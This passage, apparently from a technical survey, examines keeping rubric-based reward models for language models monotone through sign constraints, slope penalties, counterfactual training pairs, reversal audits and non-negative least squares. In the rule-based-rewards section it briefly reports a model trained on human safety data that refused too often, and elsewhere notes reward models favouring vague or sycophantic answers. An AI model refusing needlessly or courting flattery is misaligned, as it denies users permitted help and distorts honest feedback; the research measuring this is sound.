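Measurement faults can also produce a wrong sign. Kennedy describes a consumer confidence index that got an unexpected negative coefficient because low numbers meant high confidence, and reports that economists have spent entire seminars explaining a wrong sign, only to learn later that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. A judge that applies a rating scale backwards could cause the same problem. Errors that vary with an input's true value can also reverse the sign of its coefficient. If the sign changes with the judge, as it did for readability, the scoring is an obvious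 possible cause.

Sometimes the estimate is right, but the designers had a different question in mind. In another of Kennedy's examples, a family room appears to lower the price of a house because the regression holds total floor area fixed, so the family room takes space from other rooms. Similarly, if a reward model includes length, its weight on detail applies to responses of equal length, where more detail may leave less room for explanation.

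The sign may also reflect the annotators or the comparisons they saw. If some annotators want plain language and others want technical language, a single weight averages their opposing preferences. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, found that the importance of a feature varied with the options on offer. People who saw more oily sushi showed more aversion to oiliness, though this was only a correlation. UCLA OARC's statistics tutorial *Why don't my regression coefficients make sense?* shows that fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can also flip a sign.

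A constraint can hide all of these problems because it stops the weight at zero, which makes the criterion look unimportant when it may be badly worded or badly scored. This is a reason to inspect the unconstrained weights, but not to train a policy on them. Once the scores exist, fitting a linear reward a second time takes little compute, so a developer can compare the constrained and unconstrained versions, investigate any sign that differs, and still train on the constrained one.

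Haufe and colleagues describe another check, Pattern, which relates the fitted model to each input separately. In the two-criterion example, it would show a positive relationship for the second criterion despite its weight of −0.22, which suggests that the negative weight reflects overlap or suppression rather than dislike. Kennedy warns that a researcher who mechanically changes the model to fit the data may only be fitting the peculiarities of one dataset.

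### The value of travel time

Transport economists have debated the same question about utilities fitted to people's choices of transport. These utilities have one weight on travel time and another on cost, and economists usually fit them with a logit model, of which the Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, which planners use to judge whether new transport systems are worth their cost. Both weights should be negative. But when economists let the time weight vary between people, the fitted model can give some travellers a positive time weight, which implies that they would pay for a longer journey.

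Some researchers think people may really feel this way. Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, cite work by Redmond and Mokhtarian on the positive utility of commuting and by Richardson on travellers who place no value on saving time. Redmond and Mokhtarian quote a commuter who preferred a journey of over an hour to a five-minute one because the longer trip gave them time to plan the day and unwind.

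Hess and colleagues are sceptical. They suggest that travellers may value something that comes with a longer journey, such as a walk through a park or a chance to do something else on the way. If the model has no input for these benefits, its time weight will absorb them. They also point out that, in standard economic theory, the value of saving time can fall to zero but not below it, because people who enjoyed travelling more than leisure could travel for longer until an extra minute of either was worth the same to them.

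Even so, they call it "bad practise to simply constrain the model to only produce negative values". Doing so ignores flaws in the data and missing attributes, and makes the model fit worse.

They tested several ways of modelling the time weight on 4,306 observations from a survey of travel between Toronto and Montreal. They replaced the real choices with simulated ones and gave each traveller a known time weight, which was zero for 16.5% of travellers and negative for the rest. They then fitted models that assumed different distributions of the weight.

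| Assumed distribution | Signs allowed | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Travellers with a positive time weight | Mean value of an hour, Canadian dollars | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | – | – | 0% | 69.73 | 56.21 |
| Normal | both | −3008.43 | 12.41% | 108.72 | 94.13 |
| Lognormal | negative only | −3031.20 | 0% | 120.42 | 200.10 |
| Johnson's S_B | depends on the estimated bounds | −3010.24 | 0% | 100.78 | 69.05 |

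The normal distribution fitted the choices best, but it implied that about one traveller in eight would pay for a longer journey, when none would. A bell curve with a mean close to zero extends past zero whether or not any travellers prefer longer journeys. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that an unexpected sign is real. The lognormal distribution allowed only negative weights, but its long tail greatly exaggerated the differences between travellers. Hess and colleagues preferred distributions such as Johnson's S_B, whose upper and lower limits researchers can estimate from the data.

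The experiment supports their choice of distribution more than their objection to constraints. The upper limit of the S_B distribution was not significantly different from zero, so they fixed it at zero, and the most accurate of the three models also excluded positive weights. The lognormal model's large errors came from its tail. The simulation contained no missing attributes or faulty data, so it could not test whether a constraint hides such problems.

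They advise adding any attributes correlated with travel time. If the weight on travel time is still positive, researchers should rename it, because it measures more than the effect of time, and should not use it to value time savings or compare costs and benefits. On this view, a weight with an unexpected sign can stay in a model that describes past choices, but planners should not rely on it when deciding what to change. Policy training relies on every weight in the reward in this way, so the same advice would keep an unexplained negative weight out of any reward used for training.

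## The case for partial or soft constraints

Designers are rarely equally sure how each criterion should affect the reward. They may be certain that greater readability should never lower an answer's reward, but only fairly confident that more detail should raise it. A partial constraint covers only the criteria whose direction they are sure of, and the data determine the rest. A soft constraint discourages reversals of the expected direction without forbidding them, so strong enough evidence can override it. A reward function can combine the two, for example with a hard constraint on factual accuracy, a soft one on detail, and none on length.

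### Choosing the criteria to constrain

Under partial monotonicity, the designers choose which scores go into the constrained group, x, and which go into z. Applied models often constrain only a few inputs. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, constrained 3 of 90 inputs in a model of income and 1 of 32 in a model of airline purchases.

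A criterion belongs in x if the designers would never accept a lower reward for a higher score on it when the other scores stay the same. Factual accuracy probably passes this test. Length does not, since Cao and colleagues found that the direction of its effect changed between datasets. Any criterion whose best value is in the middle of its scale also fails. Designers should also constrain near-synonyms together, such as readability and ease of understanding in Go and colleagues' reward. If they constrain only one, fitting the reward can move a penalty onto the other.

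When designers are unsure whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, they can ask people, but ordinary comparisons are a poor guide because the responses differ in several features at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public preference dataset. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then showed people pairs that differed mainly in one feature. In these pairs, list formatting had a substantially higher correlation with human preference than in the original data, and jargon had a lower one.

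### Hints and slope penalties

Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, developed an early soft method for neural networks. It adds a second term to the training objective:

1. Draw an input x that resembles the training data.
2. Pick one constrained input and move it a random distance in the direction that should raise the output. Leave the other inputs alone, and call the result x′.
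3. Compare the network's outputs y(x) and y(x′). If the output did not fall, the error for this pair is zero. Otherwise, the error is the square of the drop, (y(x) − y(x′))².
4. Average the error over many pairs, multiply it by a constant λ, and subtract it from the measure of fit that training maximises.

In Bayesian terms, the method uses a prior under which a function's probability falls exponentially as its monotonicity error grows, at a rate set by λ.

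Sill and Abu-Mostafa tested hints on two small, noisy datasets. In one, the network used six numerical features to predict which of 666 credit card applicants would default. In the other, it used five blood tests to predict how many drinks a day each of 345 patients consumed. They somewhat arbitrarily set λ to a high value, 5,000. The results are averages over 200 random splits of the data. On the drinking task, a model that predicted the mean for everyone would have an error of 1.

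| Method | Credit, test error | Credit, monotonicity error | Drinking, test error | Drinking, monotonicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | – | 0.873 | – |
| Network | 24.6% | 0.005115 | 0.920 | 0.004967 |
| Network, training stopped early | 23.4% | – | 0.871 | – |
| Network with hints | 21.8% | 0.000020 | 0.830 | 0.000002 |

Without hints, the network overfitted and did worse than a linear model. With hints, it had the lowest test error on both tasks, and its monotonicity error on new pairs fell by a factor of about 250 on the credit task and 2,500 on the drinking task. The monotonicity error did not reach zero, and Sill later described the method as enforcing monotonicity only approximately. Sill and Abu-Mostafa add that hints can help even if the true function is only roughly monotone. When examples are few and noisy, the benefit of a simpler model may outweigh the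 error from a slightly wrong assumption.

Reward designers should not infer a feature's direction from the sign of its weight in a trained linear model. Sill and Abu-Mostafa did this because the meanings of their credit features were confidential. In the Flan-T5 version of Go and colleagues' reward, the same step would have classed readability as harmful, and the hints would then have enforced the penalty.

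Liu and colleagues, in their work on certified networks, penalise the slope itself instead of the drop between two points:

loss = L(f) + λ · E[ Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

Here L(f) is the ordinary training loss, the sum runs over the constrained inputs, and E is an average over points spread evenly across the input range. Only negative slopes add to the penalty; for example, a slope of −0.3 at every point adds 0.09λ. Computing the average exactly is impractical, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from 1,024 new random points at each training step. The weight λ sets how much accuracy on the training data to trade for removing negative slopes, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty.

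When the penalty squares the slope, a negative weight w in a linear reward adds λw² to the loss. This curve is almost flat near zero, so the penalty shrinks a negative weight but never quite removes it. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with networks, whose lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero until they modified the penalty.

The point-wise loss that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2019 leaves out the square and checks slopes at the training examples:

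loss = L(f) + Σₙ max(0, −Σᵢ ∂f(xₙ)/∂xᵢ)

Developers can again weight the second term. In a linear model with one constrained input, a large enough weight brings a negative coefficient exactly to zero. But with several constrained inputs, the formula adds their slopes before checking the sign, so a strong positive slope can offset a negative one. The coefficients on the 13 ratings in the Flan-T5 reward sum to 1.238, so this penalty would be zero even though the coefficient on readability is −0.120. A reward with many criteria needs a separate penalty for each slope.

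Gupta and colleagues compared their method with a deep lattice network, which is monotone by construction. They measured the share of people for whom the output never moved the wrong way as one input varied across its range.

| Task | Method | AUC | Share with no reversal | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Lattice network | 0.917 | 100% | 5,586 |
| Income | Point-wise loss | 0.908 | 85.6% | 338 |
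| Airline purchases | Lattice network | 0.708 | 100% | 7,770 |
| Airline purchases | Point-wise loss | 0.722 | 98.5% | 1,375 |

The soft method was much faster and about as accurate, but on the income task it left reversals for roughly one person in seven. In tests on artificial data, the output went flat when the researchers weighted the penalty too heavily, because a constant function has no reversals.

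They argue that the lattice network sometimes ignores real signals. They cite a correlation of only 0.33 between education and income, which they take as a sign that the relationship may not be entirely monotone. This is weak evidence, because income could rise with education at every level and still have a correlation of 0.33 with it if income also depended on many other things. By Wang and Gupta's standard, the reversals would violate a duty to those people, whatever the data showed.

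### Training pairs that differ on one criterion

A reward model that takes only text as input has no criterion scores, so developers cannot penalise its slope with respect to a criterion such as readability. They can instead teach the direction by having a language model rewrite a response to be better on one criterion, then adding both versions to the training data with the better one marked as the winner. The pair serves the same purpose as x and x′ in a hint, but the Bradley-Terry loss always favours a wider gap between the two rewards, so it pushes the model to reward improvement on the criterion as well as to avoid penalising it.

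*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method built on such pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the criteria that matter for a given prompt, then rewrites weaker answers to improve them on one criterion and stronger answers to worsen them on one. An example in the 2026 version starts with a rejected answer about the causes of global warming. The rewrite for accuracy explains how the gases trap heat, and the rewrite for conciseness shortens the text. Neither rewrite changes only one quality. The more accurate answer, for example, is also fuller.

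To stop the reward model from learning such side effects, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so remaining differences in length or style should earn nothing. The developers keep only the synthetic pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original comparisons:

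loss = −Σ log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(D) + log σ(−D)]

A tied pair adds least to the loss when D, the difference in reward between its two answers, is 0. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt. The accuracies below are for Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

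| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

The largest gains over RRM were mostly in safety, at 10.92 points for Gemma-2-9B, though the same model did 3.32 points worse on difficult chat questions. Crome was also more robust when the researchers paraphrased answers or added irrelevant text. With the version of Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, it beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 such changes. Every variant with tied pairs outperformed one trained only on the single-criterion pairs, so teaching directions does not explain all of the gains. These tests measure whether the model picks the right answer, not how often it penalises an improvement, so they only indirectly support using single-criterion pairs.

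*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller benefits from fine-tuning five existing reward models on pairs that changed one attribute, such as length or confidence, mixed with ordinary comparisons. Average accuracy rose by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points on three tests of bias, but one model, InternLM2-7B, got worse on two of them. The researchers' own method, which edits only the model's final layer to reduce its dependence on chosen attributes, gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. That edit is meant to make superficial attributes matter less, but it does not teach a model that accuracy should raise the reward.

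The method depends on the quality of the rewrites. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) prompts a language model to focus its changes on one named attribute, but also to make the losing response better than the winner, which encourages wider changes. *DynaCF* (2026) instead uses fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, to alter surface features while keeping the main content. These rules are easier to control than free rewriting, but they work better for punctuation or formatting than for factual accuracy.

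### Counting reversals

The same kind of rewrite can test a finished reward model. An audit changes one criterion at a time and counts how often the reward moves the wrong way:

1. Collect prompts and responses like those the reward model will score.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response to be better on one criterion.
3. Have it rewrite the result again to undo the improvement, and compare the two rewrites with each other.
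4. Discard pairs in which the rewrite failed or the expected direction does not apply.
5. Count a reversal whenever the better version scores lower by more than a small tolerance, which allows for random variation in the scores.

The second rewrite comes from *RATE* (2024). A language model that changes a response's sentiment may also tidy its grammar or shift its tone, so comparing the rewrite with the original would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of sentiment. Both rewrites contain such changes, so comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the error.

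Bharadwaj and colleagues used this technique on four open reward models. They rewrote responses to add length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models often scored the vaguer answer higher, which would matter to a designer who had listed specificity as a goal.

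Audits can also test the judges that supply criterion scores. A constraint on the combined reward cannot correct errors in those scores. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had an AI agent design tests for five judges, which scored faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. In one test, the agent added belittling remarks without profanity to a neutral text, which should not lower the toxicity score. The expected direction depends on the criterion, since relevant extra detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage.

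The agent proposed 133 kinds of test. Of these, 77 passed automatic checks, and 31 of those 77 exposed at least one fault. Every judge had faults, though a single failure counted as a fault, and some faults concerned properties other than monotonicity. Even among the well-designed tests, about 29% of the rewrites did not make the requested change. An audit that skipped step 4 would therefore count many false reversals, and developers who train on unchecked rewrites would be using mislabelled pairs.

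Results also vary widely between reward models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 of them under controlled changes to the text. On chat questions, the audit flagged 7 of 10 kinds of change for internlm2-7b-reward and none for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. A small sample can also miss rare reversals. If 100 rewrites produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Reversals that sampling misses

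The main objection to soft methods is that a penalty at sampled points does not guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending, with a slope penalty on 4 of its 13 inputs. When they varied each of the four inputs alone in one person's record, the output always moved in the right direction. But the network gave a higher output to another record that was no higher on any of the four inputs and identical on the rest.

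Suppose a reward function gives a response 0.5 if it is both readable and relevant, 0 if it is only one of these, and 1 if it is neither. Making a good response less readable or less relevant lowers the reward, as it should, but making it worse in both ways raises the reward to 1. An audit that changes one criterion at a time can still catch this fault, but only if it also starts from bad responses. For example, if a response is neither readable nor relevant, improving either quality lowers the reward from 1 to 0.

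Policy training makes such gaps more serious because it searches for whatever scores highly. Liu and colleagues close them by raising λ until a solver proves that no negative slope remains, which turns the soft constraint into a hard one. A linear reward has no such gaps because its slope is the same everywhere.

### When the designers are wrong

The reply to this objection is that a soft constraint can give way if the designers chose the wrong direction. In Sill and Abu-Mostafa's objective, the penalty stays the same size while the evidence grows with every example. For a linear reward with a squared penalty, if the other weights stay fixed, the fitted value of a negative weight is roughly

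w ≈ ŵ / (1 + 2λ/(nh))

where ŵ is the weight without any penalty, n is the number of comparisons and h is the information each one carries about the weight. Take ŵ = −0.120, λ = 2,500 and h = 0.25, which is about right for close comparisons when the score differences have a variance of 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the weight is −0.006, so the designers' belief almost settles the matter. With 20,000 it is −0.060, and with 200,000 it is −0.109.

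A soft constraint protects best against errors from small samples and least against consistent errors in scoring. Enough data will override the constraint whether the designer was mistaken or the judge makes the same mistake every time, and the fit provides no way to distinguish the two cases. More ratings from Flan-T5 would produce a readability penalty just as surely as evidence that people dislike readable text.

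Soft methods can also enforce a constraint when they should relax it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra training pairs in which one of the five features had been added to the losing response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did, so the new pairs pushed them further from human judgement.

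The human votes that revealed this overcorrection could have helped researchers avoid it if consulted before training. For most features, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgements at one dollar each, so checking a direction costs about $300 in participant payments.

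## Regression with sign constraints

The simplest way to guarantee that a better score on a criterion never lowers the reward is to use a linear reward with no negative weights. Designers first code every criterion so that a higher score is better, multiplying the score by −1 if it measures a fault such as sycophancy. They then fit the weights as usual, but allow only values of zero or more.

### Fitting non-negative weights

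If each response has an overall rating y, the method is non-negative least squares:

minimise the average of (y − w₁s₁ − … − wₖsₖ)², with every wⱼ ≥ 0

For comparisons, the same restriction applies to the logistic regression that comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let dⱼ be the winner's score on criterion j minus the loser's. The problem is then:

minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−(w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ))), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

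Both problems are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Developers can also leave some weights unconstrained. Gaebler and colleagues refitted their reward with non-negative weights on desirable behaviours and non-positive weights on undesirable ones, but did not constrain the weights on two items. These items measured how fully a response argued for liberal and for conservative positions, and neither weight had a correct sign.

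A short calculation shows whether a set of weights solves the least-squares problem. For each criterion, let gⱼ be the average product of its score and the prediction error, y minus the predicted rating. If gⱼ is positive, responses with high scores on criterion j tend to have better ratings than the model predicts, so raising wⱼ would improve the fit. The weights are optimal exactly when both of these conditions hold:

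- gⱼ = 0 for every criterion with a positive weight
- gⱼ ≤ 0 for every criterion with a weight of zero

In the earlier example, two criteria correlated at 0.8 with each other, and at 0.6 and 0.4 with the rating. The unconstrained weights were 0.78 and −0.22, the second being negative because of the overlap between the criteria. With the constraint, the weights become 0.6 and 0, and the conditions confirm that this is the solution:

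g₁ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

g₂ = 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08

The explained variance falls from 37.8% to 36%. It would fall to 32.8% if a developer replaced the −0.22 weight with zero but kept the other weight at 0.78. The 0.78 weight was right only in combination with the negative one, so developers should refit the model instead of deleting negative weights.

The logistic version has the same two conditions, with gⱼ equal to the sum of (1 − p)dⱼ over all comparisons, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result. Comparisons that the model predicted confidently and correctly therefore add little to the sum. A criterion's weight stays at zero if winners did not score higher on it than losers on average, with each comparison weighted by 1 − p.

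### Finding the solution

Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published the classic algorithm for non-negative least squares in 1974. It works out which criteria should have positive weights by adding them one at a time:

1. Set every weight to zero and make every criterion inactive.
2. Compute gⱼ for the inactive criteria. If none is positive, stop.
3. Activate the criterion with the largest gⱼ.
4. Run ordinary least squares on the active criteria only.
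5. If all the new weights are positive, adopt them and return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, move from the current weights towards the new ones, but only until a weight reaches zero. Make that criterion inactive and return to step 4.

In the example, g starts at 0.6 for the first criterion and 0.4 for the second. The algorithm activates the first criterion and gives it a weight of 0.6. This makes g₂ negative, so the algorithm stops.

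Step 6 matters when a criterion that looked useful early on becomes redundant. Suppose the algorithm had activated the second criterion first, with a weight of 0.4. Adding the first criterion would then give least-squares weights of 0.78 and −0.22. The algorithm would move the weights only 64% of the way there, stopping at 0.5 and 0 to keep the second weight from going negative. It would then drop the second criterion and refit the first, again getting a weight of 0.6.

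For comparisons, projected gradient descent is a simple alternative. Each step changes every weight by a small multiple of gⱼ, then resets any negative weight to zero. With 80 or 90 criteria, either calculation takes far less computation than having a language model score the responses.

### What a weight of zero means

The constraint often leaves several weights at exactly zero. If the weight on readability is one of them, writing more readably doesn't change a policy's reward. If long, dense sentences also raise the score for detail, readability can decline during training without any loss of reward.

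Designers who want a criterion to count toward the reward can set its minimum weight above zero. In the example, requiring the second weight to be at least 0.05 lowers the first weight to 0.56 and reduces the explained variance from 36% to 35.1%. Most of this loss can be predicted from g₂. Raising the minimum from zero to a small number c reduces the explained variance by about 2 × 0.08 × c, or 0.8 percentage points here. The criteria with the most negative gⱼ are therefore the ones whose constraints conflict most with the data, and they are worth investigating.

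A weight of zero does not show that annotators ignore a criterion. When two criteria overlap heavily, the constraint can put all the weight on one of them because of a trivial difference in their correlations with the rating. Suppose readability and ease of understanding correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.56 with the rating. Non-negative least squares gives readability a weight of 0.60 and ease of understanding a weight of zero. If another sample of responses swapped their correlations with the rating, the weights would swap too.

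Of the two versions, only the first would give a policy trained on it a direct incentive to raise the readability score. Designers can avoid this discrepancy by averaging near-synonyms into one score, or by adding a penalty on squared weights, which tends to divide the weight between them. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the two weights in this example become 0.42 and 0.15.

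### Less overfitting without a tuning parameter

With many criteria and few ratings, an unconstrained regression fits noise. The usual remedy is a penalty such as the lasso, which adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Developers have to choose that multiple, usually by cross-validation. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) and *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (Meinshausen, 2012) independently showed that requiring the weights to be non-negative can have a similar effect with nothing to tune, provided the inputs meet a certain condition.

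The constraint works by stopping overlapping criteria from cancelling each other. If two standardised criteria correlate at 0.8, weights of 5 and −5 produce a reward with a variance of only 10, compared with 90 for weights of 5 and 5. An unconstrained regression can therefore use large opposite weights to fit small chance differences between the two scores. If the weights must be non-negative, large weights on such criteria always cause large swings in the predicted rating, which would usually fit the data badly.

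Slawski and Hein's condition requires every weighted average of the standardised criteria, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, to have a variance of at least some positive constant τ², however many criteria there are. A reward whose weights add up to W then has a variance of at least τ²W², which limits W much as an explicit penalty would. In the two-criterion example, the equal average has the lowest variance, 0.9. Under this condition, the additional prediction error from estimating the weights shrinks at least as fast as √(log k / n), where k is the number of criteria and n the number of ratings. The method can therefore work with more criteria than ratings.

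Uncorrelated criteria fail the condition, because an equal average of k of them has variance 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows. Slawski and Hein show that if the ratings are also pure noise, each weight has a 50% chance of being zero and is otherwise positive by chance. The expected overfitting is half that of ordinary least squares, so the sign constraint helps but does not replace a penalty.

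Meinshausen uses the same condition. It holds if every pair of criteria has a correlation above some positive number, and it can still hold if a few correlations are negative. Meinshausen also assumes that the true weights are non-negative, that only a few are positive, and that those few are not too small. Under these assumptions and a standard condition from lasso theory, the total error in the weights has an upper bound that grows very slowly with the number of criteria. At 95% confidence, going from 89 criteria to 890 raises the bound by about 15% with everything else fixed. In a test on locating faults in 1,000 simulated networks from readings at the edges, adding a lasso-style limit to the non-negative fit generally made the results worse.

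Both papers deal with ratings, but *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (2017) extends the theory to a wider class of models that includes logistic regression. The extension requires the same condition on the inputs, which for comparisons are the score differences.

The criteria that Go and colleagues used were mostly positively correlated, so they probably come close to meeting the condition. A broad rubric may not meet it. When higher scores are better on every criterion, avoiding harsh feedback may correlate negatively with avoiding soft feedback, and helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm on dangerous requests. Overfitting was also a minor concern for Go and colleagues, who had 20,000 examples and 14 inputs, but it matters more for Gaebler and colleagues, who estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings for each model.

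### Right signs with rough weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined how much the exact weights matter once the signs are right. Dawes compared human judges with linear models that used the same information. Some models had random weights with the correct signs, and others gave every standardised input the same weight. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the true outcome.

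| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in every case, and equal weights did better than random ones. Equal weights also beat regression in the two student samples, which had only about 100 people each. Regression did clearly better on the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients. So when data are scarce, most of the useful information can lie in the choice of inputs and the direction of each one's effect, while a large sample makes it worthwhile to estimate the weights.

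Equal weights are sometimes a poor choice. In the two-criterion example, they explain only 27.8% of the variance, compared with 36% for the non-negative fit, because the second criterion adds nothing useful to the first. Dawes used a few measures that experts already considered relevant, whereas a long rubric may contain many criteria that deserve little or no weight.

The formula for the ellipses' true value multiplied size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and added the products, so each quality mattered more when the others were high. An equally weighted sum of the three qualities still came very close to this nonlinear value. Dawes argued that linear models generally do well when each input has a monotone relationship with the outcome.

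Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that for some monotone preferences, even the best linear model has an error of the same order as random guessing. That is a worst case, and their results on real data are milder. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, a more flexible monotone method reduced the estimated error in the preference function by as much as 69% compared with non-negative least squares, but this gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. They also report that when preferences are linear and monotone, non-negative least squares performs as well as unconstrained regression in practice, or slightly better.

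### Sign constraints on a constitution's criteria

Gaebler and colleagues are among the few to have fitted a language model reward with explicit sign constraints. They repeated their analyses with the constrained version and describe the results as qualitatively similar. On requests where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, they compared the constrained version's rankings of responses with those of five neural reward models. The correlations were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS, nearly as high overall as for the unconstrained version. The constraint therefore did not badly distort the reward, but the comparison cannot establish whether it improved the reward, because the neural models may share the biases that the constraint is meant to remove.

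In another test, they altered the preference data so that job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes were preferred more often. Policies trained with standard neural rewards picked up much of this bias, but those trained with either version of the rubric reward changed little. The rubric could record that a response treated people differently by gender but not which gender it favoured, so the protection came mainly from the choice of criteria, not the signs.

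A sign constraint may not be enough to discourage sycophancy. Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's unconstrained reward, and forbidding positive values would most likely leave that weight at zero, so sycophancy would be neither rewarded nor penalized. To discourage it, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty that they chose themselves. As they increased the penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

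### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

An earlier system from OpenAI shows why the right sign can depend on the request. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a small linear model to an existing reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ

Most of the inputs φ were a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response was true, such as "contains a short apology". Five more were probabilities that the response belonged to a broader class, from ideal to disallowed. There were 20 inputs for requests the model should firmly refuse, 23 for requests it should decline gently, such as those about self-harm, and 18 for requests it should fulfil.

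The rules ranked four synthetic responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted the weights with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

This loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other, so only pairs that are misranked or closer than that affect the fit. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough for a low error rate.

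Mu and colleagues describe a penalty on large weights but mention no restriction on signs. Their rules specified directions that varied with the type of request. Encouraging the user to seek professional help was undesirable in a firm refusal but required in a gentle one, so a sign constraint would have to be set separately for each. Because the rules determined the rankings, annotators' biases could not directly reverse a sign. Overlap between inputs could still reverse one, since the researchers calculated the class probabilities from statements they also used as inputs. The weights also had to correct the helpfulness reward, so if that reward already gave too much credit for apologies, the best additional weight on an apology could be negative.

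In human evaluations, the system scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and needless refusals. A model trained with human safety data scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too often.

The researchers also tried setting the class weights by hand, from 1 for ideal responses to −1 for disallowed ones. In automated tests of a smaller policy, the hand-set weights scored 93.1 on the combined measure and the fitted weights scored 94.1, a difference within the margin of error. But only 2.9% of firm refusals had the ideal style with hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised their share to 67.5%. The weights therefore had to be large enough relative to the helpfulness reward, as well as have the correct signs.

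### Weights from the spread of the scores

A different method, ENCORE, guarantees positive weights without fitting them to preferences at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had a language model score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, from 0 to 1. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values and zero when they are all the same. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

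wⱼ = e^(−Hⱼ/τ) / (e^(−H₁/τ) + … + e^(−Hₖ/τ))

Hⱼ is the entropy of rule j, and τ, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. The weights add up to 1 and are all positive, so the reward is monotone in every rule's score. The differences between weights are fairly small. For example, if the scores were multiples of 0.1, the maximum entropy would be about 2.4, so no rule could have more than about 3.3 times the weight of another.

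On the safety tasks in RewardBench, ENCORE was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small neural network that learned to combine the rules. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that ordinary training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight, but it assumes that such rules fail to separate good responses from bad ones. That does not follow from high entropy. Scores can be spread evenly because the judge is guessing or because responses vary in quality. The pattern may hold for safety rules, which most responses either clearly follow or clearly break. Readability varies by degrees, so a good judge would produce widely spread scores, and ENCORE would give the readability rule less weight. A judge that gave every response the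 same score would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, although its scores could not affect any ranking.

ENCORE also cannot detect a rule that the judge applies backwards. It sets weights without using human preferences, so the rule would keep a positive weight and reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A sign-constrained regression would probably set the weight to zero, because the preferred responses would score lower on that rule.

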